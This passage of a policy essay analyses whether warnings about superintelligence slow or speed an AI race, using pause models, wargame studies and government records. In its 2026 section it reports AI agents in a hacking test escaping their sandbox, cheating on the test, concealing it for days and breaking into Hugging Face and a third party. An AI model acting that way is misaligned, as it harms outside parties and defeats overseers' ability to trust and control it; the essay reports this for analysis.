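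In the same weeks, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues announced the first "nuclear winter" results. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to chill much of the planet. A first strike might therefore ruin the attacker even if the victim never fired back. In the race models, uncontrolled ASI likewise ruins both sides. Reagan referred to warnings of this kind in a 1985 interview, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that year, said long afterwards that they had spurred him to act. Both men clearly knew about the research, but it is much harder to show that they would have acted differently without it, since Gorbachev also had a struggling economy and needed to spend less on weapons.

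Soviet leaders already feared an accidental war before Able Archer. In June 1983, five months before the exercise, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told a former American ambassador that war "could happen through miscalculation".

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. Chris Painter is president of METR, one of the organisations that investigated the case. He told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, of which some 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to conceal this. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional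 Oversight* (Branch, 2026) adds that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off, and that the agents also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

At the end of July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken out of test environments and into outside systems on three occasions, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios count of incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm.

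Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had proposed a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, but it doesn't settle how serious the break-in was. Signs that appear only in research or controlled tests belong at level 1. Level 4 covers widespread incidents in products, several warning signs in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. The break-in began as a controlled test but ended with some features of level 4.

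### Proof of danger, bad testing or publicity

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots", and said that people might not be so lucky next time. *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI used the same phrase. It adds that people first discussed the behaviour as agents finding ways around safeguards, and only later cited it as evidence that AI may become difficult to control.

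Others saw the incidents as a testing failure. Yann LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, argues that an agent that does something it shouldn't has not been tested enough, and compares it to a car or an aircraft engine (Forbes BiH, *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*). Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person, but also reports that researchers are increasingly concerned.

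The testing was clearly at fault, but this is still worrying because developers rely on tests to find out whether a model is safe, and a failed test shouldn't damage other people's property. Companies in a race are also more likely to make this kind of mistake. Branch calls the incident a "foreseeable governance failure" and treats the bad testing as a reason for more alarm about the companies.

The most dismissive critics saw the warnings that followed as publicity. The AI researcher Andrew Ng described them as a "wave of PR", and the investor Steve Eisman accused the companies of trying to "manufacture a crisis" that would lead to regulation and protect them from competitors (Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*). Huang asked what better way there was to create demand than "to create a problem", according to Townhall's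 *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026). He sells chips and would lose sales in a slowdown, so he isn't neutral either. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) blames journalists for accepting the industry's account of how powerful its agents are.

The break-in was real. Hugging Face detected it, outside investigators examined it, and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit and a Senate investigation. A company can still use a real and embarrassing incident to promote its technology, since an agent that can break into another firm is also an impressive product. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who had little reason to flatter OpenAI, called the attack a turning point for cybersecurity but rejected predictions of doom.

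These readings imply different changes in belief. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a state that races and wins will cause a catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with equal rivals and the speed gain held fixed, raising that estimate to 15% would lower her threshold for joining a pause from 6.8 to 1.6. To raise her estimate that much, the break-in would have to be about 3.4 times as likely if racing leads to catastrophe as if it doesn't. If she agrees with LeCun, she will think a leaky sandbox could have produced the break-in either way. She might then consider it only 1.3 times as likely, which would raise her estimate to 6.4% and lower her threshold only to about 5.

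### Who changed position

Many of the politicians who responded to the break-in had wanted to regulate AI before it happened. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI on 10 September, but a year earlier he had introduced a bill that mentioned loss of control. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, could hardly have written it from scratch in two days. They probably already had a solution and were waiting for a problem to apply it to, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

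Congressman Jay Obernolte cited the break-in as a reason to give more resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing government body. Congresswoman Lori Trahan cited Anthropic's disclosure in urging Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, an AI oversight bill she had written with Obernolte. The three state legislators who called the incidents a "warning shot" asked companies to negotiate a pace of development that outsiders could verify (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties later formed a caucus to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions.

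Company leaders' statements are better evidence that people changed their minds. Sam Altman called the break-in the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". By late September, he and Amodei were both calling for slower development, and Amodei's essay cited the attack. President Trump, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta still opposed a slowdown.

At the Senate hearing, some senators who accepted the danger still hesitated to slow down. Senator Gary Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because China might not impose similar limits. Senator Joni Ernst was sure that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The break-in had given the senators a reason to fear the technology but no new reason to trust Beijing, and in a coordination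 game a state needs both to slow down. Chinese leaders could read about the incident too, but could easily conclude that American companies were careless and that their own would do better.

### Too many causes at once

The incidents came close together with other events that could have changed the same minds.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **21 July** | OpenAI discloses its agents' part in the break-in |
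| **23 July** | The press reports the kill-switch bill |
| **28 July** | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| **30 July** | Anthropic discloses three breaches |
| **August** | Outside investigators publish their findings |
| **8 September** | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| **10 September** | Hawley opens his investigation |
| **12 September** | Amodei publishes his essay |
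| **29–30 September** | AI companies sign the White House accord, and senators hold their hearing |

Companies were also developing stronger models throughout these months. Hawley's investigation came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but only two days after Coxon's resignation. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* suggests that lawmakers were responding to both. Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. Polls taken before and after July don't settle the matter either, because general attitudes to AI barely changed.

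By December there were more possible causes, as Democrats had won control of Congress and a scandal over Nvidia had drawn attention to chip sales to China. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that urgency in Congress grew after hearings on the scandal. It also describes a new campaign to halt frontier AI development, which its organisers based on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

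The remedies people asked for give some clue to what moved them. Those who cited the break-in mostly wanted remedies for break-ins, such as shutdown switches, incident reports and legal liability. At the hearing Hawley summed up his proposal as "if you break it, you pay for it". Senator Bernie Sanders, who announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the week Coxon resigned, spoke of a technology that was escaping its makers' control. But politicians also choose the event that best fits the bill they already want, so a match between the two is weak evidence that the event led to the bill.

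The kill-switch bill is the easiest response to trace to the break-in, because it came before the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. But Lieu's press release attributed the bill to both the break-in and the Trump administration's earlier use of export controls to restrain two of Anthropic's models.

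## Why warnings can also speed up a race

In the race models, a warning raises a government's estimate of the danger without changing its other beliefs. Real warnings usually change other beliefs too. An official who hears that AI could escape human control and defeat every army on Earth also hears how powerful it could be. She might decide that her country should stay away from it, or she might decide that her country should get it first.

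An official can accept most of the warning and still favour racing if she doubts only the part about control. Some experts expect the first state with ASI to dominate the world, while others expect ASI to destroy it. Amadori and colleagues find that the two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its builders will be able to control it.

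### When the prize grows with the danger

The model by Roussel and colleagues can show what happens when a warning changes both the cost of uncontrolled ASI, *C*, and the winner's advantage, *W*. In this example, the two rivals are equal, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Suppose the leaders of both states think a catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good (*C* = 1.0), and that coming second safely would still be worth 30% of a win (*W* = 0.7). *C* is above the threshold for joining a pause, which is about 0.81, so a joint pause is stable. Then they read a warning that raises *C* to 1.4 but also convinces them that the winner takes everything, which raises *W* to 1. The threshold is now 1.59, which is above *C*, so only racing is stable even though the leaders fear a catastrophe more than before.

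| What leaders believe | Payoff if both pause | Payoff from racing alone | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the warning** (*C* = 1.0, *W* = 0.7) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 85% |
| **More danger only** (*C* = 1.4, *W* = 0.7) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 63% |
| **More danger, and winner takes all** (*C* = 1.4, *W* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.52 | It races even if it is certain |

The pause was fragile to begin with, because each state needed to be 85% sure that the other would pause too. A warning that conveyed only the danger would have made the pause more stable.

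A warning can also backfire by making victory look more valuable, because the model measures *C* against the value of a safe win. Suppose leaders give a safe win 100 points, a safe second place 30 and a catastrophe −100, as in the table's starting case. If they come to value a safe win at 200 points, *C* falls to 0.5, even though they still rate a catastrophe at −100. *W* rises to 0.85, because the 30 points for second place are now a smaller share of the value of a safe win. A joint pause would then be stable only if they also came to rate a catastrophe at −240 or worse.

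A warning that changed *C* and *W* in the other direction, or changed *C* by enough, wouldn't have this effect. *W* can't go above 1, so leaders who still put *C* at 3 after hearing the warning would prefer a joint pause. The example also assumes that the warning doesn't change how likely leaders think a catastrophe is. If the warning raised their estimate from 15% to 17% and the speed gain from racing stayed the same, a joint pause would be stable again, even with *W* at 1 and *C* at 1.4.

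The leaders most at risk of drawing the wrong lesson are therefore those who believe ASI would be powerful but think they would probably keep control of it. If they put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, raising *W* from 0.7 to 1 raises the threshold from 4.4 to 6.8. A leader who thought a catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory would be good would then switch from accepting a joint pause to racing.

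### Fear of AI and fear of China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined both fears in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He thought AI might not do what its makers intended, and he used this as an argument for getting ahead, because a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down to work on safety at the most dangerous moment. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and power plants to beat China. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if China accepted limits on the technology.

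The model gives the argument some support, because a state that is far enough ahead can pause while its rival races. But if two states are level and both try to build such a lead, they are racing. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack before the United States finished, and that the United States would want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would want to do this.

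*AI 2027*, the scenario that Vice President Vance read, also mixes warnings about AI with reasons to build it. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a passage that warns that AIs might go rogue and then describes people who feel they must carry on "or they will catastrophically lose to China". In the ending where people slow down, AI turns out to be "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". A reader could take the scenario as a reason to stop or as a description of what the winner gets.

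These examples show that the same argument can contain both fear of losing control and enthusiasm for racing. It is harder to show that warnings created the enthusiasm. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in 2024, after the best-known warnings of 2023. The timing fits the idea that warnings had drawn attention to the benefits of getting AGI first, but the Commission's job is to monitor competition with China, and it might have recommended the same thing anyway. The Manhattan Project comparison also predates those warnings. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up.

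The history of American chip controls gives better evidence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern about the misuse of advanced AI became, in 2021 and 2022, a concern that China would misuse it or reach AGI first. This led to a policy of helping American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down, beginning with the export controls of October 2022. Transformer reports that Jason Matheny, one of the people behind those controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, officials also adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would dominate.

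So people who worried about catastrophe did help bring the race into government thinking. But the worry The Cairo Review describes was that an authoritarian state would misuse AI, which is much more directly about a rival than loss of control is. A government warned that the wrong people might use AI has a reason to get it first, but if the warning is that nobody could control AI, the government has reason to doubt that getting it first would help.

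In January 2025, a rival's progress was enough to strengthen calls to compete. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The model can't have caused a decision made the day it came out, so Sacks was using it to defend a policy the administration already wanted.

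Others drew a different lesson from DeepSeek. Dario Amodei argued for stricter chip controls, writing that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund also defended controls, quoting a complaint by DeepSeek's chief executive that chip bans, not money, were his company's problem. They had all learned from the model that the United States was less far ahead than they had thought. As with the missile gap, a government can speed up for that reason whether or not anyone has warned it about losing control of AI.

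### Who promotes the race, and what they gain

Researchers worried about talk of an AI race well before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the harm of describing AI development as a race from the harm of an actual race. They warn that developers could cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict could rise. They ask what researchers can do about this and look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

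In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China, and one of them presents their argument in the Transformer article. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, when California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal.

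The benefits include government contracts, investment and lighter regulation. Alexandr Wang's company Scale AI, for example, won a $249 million contract with the Department of Defense in 2022, while he was warning Congress about Chinese spending. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the race brings American AI companies patronage from their own government and potentially from other countries that want a chance to compete.

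Companies have cited the same race to support opposite policies. Anthropic has argued for keeping advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's view of how to win suits its business or its beliefs. The Transformer article accepts that some advocates are sincere and discloses that the magazine's main funder also funded some of the organisations that shaped Biden's policy.

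Most of this lobbying was not mainly a response to warnings about loss of control. Andreessen Horowitz was fighting a safety law, and Marc Andreessen, one of its founders, told people who feared the technology that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance. If safety researchers had kept quiet, he would have had less to argue against, but the industry would still have wanted contracts and light regulation.

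Talk of a race can also weaken people in the rival country who want to slow down. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening of the American AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for safety advocates in China. This is one person's account, but a Chinese official who favours restraint has to persuade colleagues that the United States might also show restraint, and such language can make that harder.

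### What informed players do

Strategy games let researchers watch people who know about the danger choose between caution and speed. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, universities, insurers and other organisations. In at least 10 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so.

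Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator works out the results. Any team that builds the most advanced kind of AI must roll dice to find out whether the AI is safe.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy this AI the option to delay because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Players representing companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on it near the end. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually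 at least one cheated.

These players had heard the warnings, often in great detail, and still went ahead. This is evidence that knowing about the danger doesn't produce restraint by itself. But the study can't show that the warnings made them race, because it had no comparison group of players who hadn't heard them. Players also lose nothing real when the dice go badly, and they have no reason to wait when the game is about to end.

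Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and mainly from the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, so the people playing Chinese leaders were largely guessing.

The facilitators came to see an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical, because without one the losing side tended to see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. Such an agreement would lower *W* and could also stop a warning from backfiring, since a state that expects to survive defeat has less reason to race when it learns how powerful ASI might be. The facilitators admit that nobody yet knows how to make sure the winner would keep its promise.

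### Warning without advertising

People who issue warnings can answer that leaders would see the value of winning the race even without them. NDU Press (2019) cites Vladimir Putin's remark that the nation that rules in AI "will be the ruler of the world", Xi Jinping's commitment to make China the dominant AI power by 2030, and American fears of a "Sputnik moment". All of these predate the open letters of 2023. If leaders already believe that the winner takes everything, a warning can't raise *W*, but it can still raise *C* or the perceived chance of a catastrophe.

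This reply is convincing about AI in general but less so about superintelligence. A president can expect AI to improve his army without imagining it could disarm a nuclear rival. That idea spread largely through people who took superintelligence seriously, including Aschenbrenner, who claimed the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". By 2026, it was several years too late to keep the idea from governments.

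A warning could be worded to stress that nobody knows how to control ASI, so the winner would be ruined along with everyone else. Research on nuclear winter similarly suggested that a first strike would ruin the country that launched it. The 2023 sentence on extinction also mentions no winner. By contrast, a general could easily have taken Amodei's warning that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet as the description of a weapon.

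No wording can remove this effect completely, because an AI that could destroy humanity would have to be extremely powerful. But a warning could emphasize evidence that developers fail to control their systems, which lowers the expected value of winning the race. The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful example because OpenAI gained nothing from its agents' success and faced an investigation and a lawsuit.

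Sceptics would rather persuade officials that superintelligence is a distraction. Carnegie Endowment (2023) cautioned that impressive performance on some tasks can mislead people into expecting humanlike intelligence. This argument was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. Officials who stop believing in superintelligence also have less reason to pay for precautions, as well as less reason to race. According to Transformer, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction, and the administration instead pursued the worldwide spread of American technology.

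### The charge that alarm is good for business

The belief that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous is also a reason to invest in it, so the critics who dismissed the warnings of 2026 as publicity, or as a bid for rules that would keep out competitors, deserve a serious answer. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and is said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

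The evidence fits sincere belief just as well. Someone who expected AI to transform the economy would probably both warn about it and invest in it. University scientists and people who have resigned from AI companies have issued similar warnings, though they have much less to sell. Companies that want customers to trust a product also have a reason not to say that it might escape human control and kill people.

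The record on regulation also counts against the simplest version of the charge. In the campaigns that Transformer describes, companies and investors mostly used fear of China to resist rules. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who shared its "pro-AI agenda". This evidence is not conclusive, because a company can favour one kind of regulation while opposing another.

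Another complaint is that warnings help companies by drawing attention away from harm they are already doing. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that governments set up taskforces for hypothetical systems while protections for workers and limits on surveillance fall behind. Survey experiments found that warnings did not distract the public from present harms, but officials' time is more limited than the public's capacity to worry, so the complaint could still be correct about governments.

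The motive behind a warning matters when an official decides how much to trust it, but doesn't determine whether it speeds up a race. A sincere scientist who dwells on what ASI could do to an enemy raises *W* as much as a salesman who does the same. Companies do have more reason than scientists to choose that emphasis, because calling their product immensely powerful attracts investors, while saying they can't control it attracts lawsuits. The same person can also give both messages. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", and in November 2026 he warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI.

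### Evidence that could settle it

Researchers could test this double effect by randomly assigning different briefings to officials or experienced players of a game like Intelligence Rising. One group would read about ASI's power and the risk of losing control of it, a second would read only about how control could fail, and a comparison group would read nothing. Everyone would then estimate how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how much it matters to come first, before choosing whether to pause. If the first group raced more than the comparison group, and had mainly raised its estimates of the winner's advantage, that would suggest that warnings about ASI's power speed up the race. If the second group raced less than the comparison group, warnings might avoid this effect by describing only the failures of control.

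Government records could show whether this happens outside experiments. Drafts and minutes from the Commission would reveal whether its members wanted a Manhattan Project because of what safety researchers had told them, Chinese progress, or lobbying. Chinese records would be at least as useful, since American essays about decisive advantage may have frightened officials in Beijing more than those in Washington.

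Testing the charge against the companies requires different evidence, such as internal forecasts and safety reports, which would show whether executives believed their public warnings. If a company told the Senate that loss of control was likely while its own staff put the chance near zero, the critics would be right about that company. If the private estimates were as alarming as the public ones, officials would have good reason to take the warning seriously, even if the company profits from it.

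## What policymakers believe, and what their governments did

Worried researchers and voters can slow a race only if they persuade the people in office. Politicians' beliefs are hard to measure because they seldom answer surveys and usually speak to persuade. Their actions are easier to observe, but a government may act on AI for reasons unrelated to the risk of losing control of it.

### What officials believe

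Surveys of officials are rare. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but by the second survey most of them supported it, and ChatGPT may well have changed their minds. However, most of the harms these officials expected did not involve losing control of AI, and local officials don't decide how fast a country develops it.

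National legislators more often reveal their views by signing public statements. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Like an open letter, the list shows nothing about the members who didn't sign. Many policymakers may have no settled view, since the simulated crises at the Institute for Security and Technology showed how little they knew about the subject.

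Some leaders have mentioned the danger in speeches. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI to the European Parliament. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it the following month. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but told people not to lose sleep over it. Neither leader gave a probability, so it is unclear how likely they thought the danger was.

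President Trump sounds much less worried. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people need to watch. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping said their countries should make sure AI always remains under human control.

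Official texts are somewhat better evidence than speeches because more people have to agree on the wording. Several now mention loss of control or a similar risk.

| Text | The danger it names | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **President Biden's executive order**, October 2023 | AI that evades human control through deception | Developers had to report safety tests of the largest models, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
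| **Bletchley Declaration**, November 2023 | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Nothing binding |
| **European Union's AI Act**, 2024 | The same, in almost the same words | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk |
| **China's AI Safety Governance Framework**, September 2024 | AI that seeks power and tries to seize control from people | Nothing binding |
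| **California's Senate Bill 53**, September 2025 | A model that evades the control of its developer or user | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| **White House accord**, September 2026 | Models that hack into systems without anyone intending it | Voluntary controls and audits |

None of these texts limits how fast anyone may develop AI. They also differ in how much they show about what policymakers believe. A legislator who votes for a long bill may not have read its clause on loss of control, or may not agree with it.

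Counts of how often officials mention superintelligence have become even harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. Searches of American documents will show a sudden rise in the term that autumn, but much of it will refer to ordinary AI. The Justice Department, for example, announced a Super Intelligence Task Force in November. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, quotes the memorandum behind it. The task force's stated aims are to protect American leadership and prevent misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and they do not mention systems that escape human control.

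### A test of whether belief mattered

Perceived danger probably influenced a decision if the people who made it had become more concerned beforehand and gave that concern as a reason, and if other explanations fit the facts less well. The main alternatives are rivalry with China, pressure from industry, a coming election and a change of governing party.

Each condition is weak on its own. Concern about AI rose in 2023, but so did almost everything else connected with AI, because ChatGPT had just made it famous. Politicians tend to cite whatever reason sounds best. An explanation that fits the public record poorly may still fit the minutes of a private meeting.

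The test also has to identify which danger officials feared. Worrying that criminals will use AI to rob banks gives an official no reason to think that her own country's AI would turn on it. Fear of misuse can even justify racing, if she thinks better American AI is the best defence.

The kind of decision a government made matters just as much. Some decisions concern oversight, such as who tests a model, who hears about accidents and who answers for them. Others concern pace, meaning how fast companies may make their models more capable. A government can oversee companies closely and still let them develop models as fast as they can. Oversight can slow development if the tests take long enough or a regulator can block a release, but usually only by weeks or months. The race models are about whether states would accept much longer delays.

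### 2023: new oversight, no brakes

Britain comes closest to passing the test. In March 2023 Sunak's government published its plans for AI, titled "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". In April it set aside £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt advanced models. Late in May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office acknowledged that they had discussed existential threats. In June he announced a summit on AI safety. By November the government had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, redirecting money meant mainly for building AI to testing models for dangerous abilities.

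Sunak said he held the summit because of the danger, and the other explanations are weaker. Rivalry with China would have been a reason to exclude it, but he invited it despite objections from within his own party. AI was unlikely to win him the next election. Industry pressure is harder to dismiss because he listened to the company heads, and a summit also suited Britain, which wanted more influence after leaving the European Union. But neither explains why he chose to talk about losing control of AI when he could have hosted a summit on growth.

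The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, but they did not agree to slow down. Sunak had said shortly before that Britain would not rush to regulate.

Two days before the summit, President Biden signed the executive order. It used a law designed for national emergencies to make companies report the results of safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that AI's abilities had impressed and alarmed the president, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to his worries. Reed's account is unusually direct evidence that a president's fears had grown before he acted.

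But the order also covered other dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and long parts of it dealt with discrimination, jobs and privacy. Biden's staff had published a plan to protect people's rights from AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A Democratic president might well have signed a similar order if nobody had mentioned extinction, although he would have had less reason to ask about models that deceive the people in charge of them.

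Meanwhile, the US government was trying to slow China's AI development. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023, the same month as Biden's executive order on AI. American companies had to report on their largest models, but the government did not limit how fast they could train them.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the warnings of 2023, so those warnings can't have prompted it. They may have influenced the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared. In late 2023, France and Germany, which had promising AI companies, tried to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation. The rules survived in a milder form, so industry pressure is a better explanation for their weakness than for their existence.

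The United States set up a safety institute soon after Britain did, and by the Seoul summit of May 2024 several governments had agreed to link theirs in a network. The British and American institutes relied on companies' cooperation and could not forbid the release of a model. Together with the order and the declaration, the institutes show that concern about advanced AI had newly reached the top of several governments. Those governments responded by trying to learn more.

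### 2025: a change of party

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In June the administration renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July it published an AI Action Plan for winning the race.

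If concern drives policy, concern should have fallen before this reversal, but the evidence that it did is mixed. Americans' fear of extinction had fallen since 2023, but their general unease about AI had not. The AI Impacts survey suggests that researchers had, if anything, become slightly more worried, though it did not come out until September 2026.

A change of party explains the repeal of Biden's AI order far better than a change in anyone's estimate of the danger. The Republican Party had already pledged to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, about five months before YouGov found fear of extinction at its lowest. The party said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Voters then chose Trump, mostly for other reasons, and he repealed it.

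Pressure from industry is also a plausible explanation for the change in policy, since investors had campaigned against safety rules and some of them had supported Trump. Rivalry with China explains the change less well than the speeches suggest. Biden's officials worried about China too, as their chip controls show, so a rivalry that was already strong in 2024 can't by itself explain why policy changed in January 2025. The Chinese model that shocked Washington came out on the day of the revocation, so it probably didn't prompt the decision.

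Belief may still have played a part. An election can change how a government perceives the risk without changing anyone's mind, by replacing worried officials with unworried ones. Vance plainly thought others were overstating the danger, but he may have thought so because he already wanted faster development. The test can't separate these explanations, because the new beliefs and the new policy arrived with the same administration. The reversal does count against the idea that governments simply follow rising concern among experts or steady unease among voters.

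The reversal was also less complete than it looked, because the administration rejected the alarm about AI but kept some of the oversight. The renamed institute kept testing models, with more emphasis on national security. The Action Plan recommended research into how to understand and control AI systems, as well as evaluations of the most advanced ones for security risks.

Britain also changed governing parties when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. Labour kept Sunak's institute, though it too changed the name, from "Safety" to "Security", in February 2025. So a new governing party does not have to undo its predecessor's work on AI. In the United States, AI safety had become associated with one party, which made it vulnerable when that party lost power.

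### September 2026: the refusal

By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Dario Amodei had asked for a slower pace of AI development. Trump responded with one decision about pace and two about oversight.

He refused to slow the pace. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." When he met Xi later that month, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After their next meeting, in November, he gave a different reason, telling Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" regulations, but not if they were going to "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

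Trump may see the danger and think that losing to China would be worse. But he also says that the United States is leading "by a lot", which makes that argument harder to sustain. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning a winner-takes-all race at equal speeds should pause even if its rival races, provided it puts *C*, the cost of uncontrolled ASI, above 1.35.

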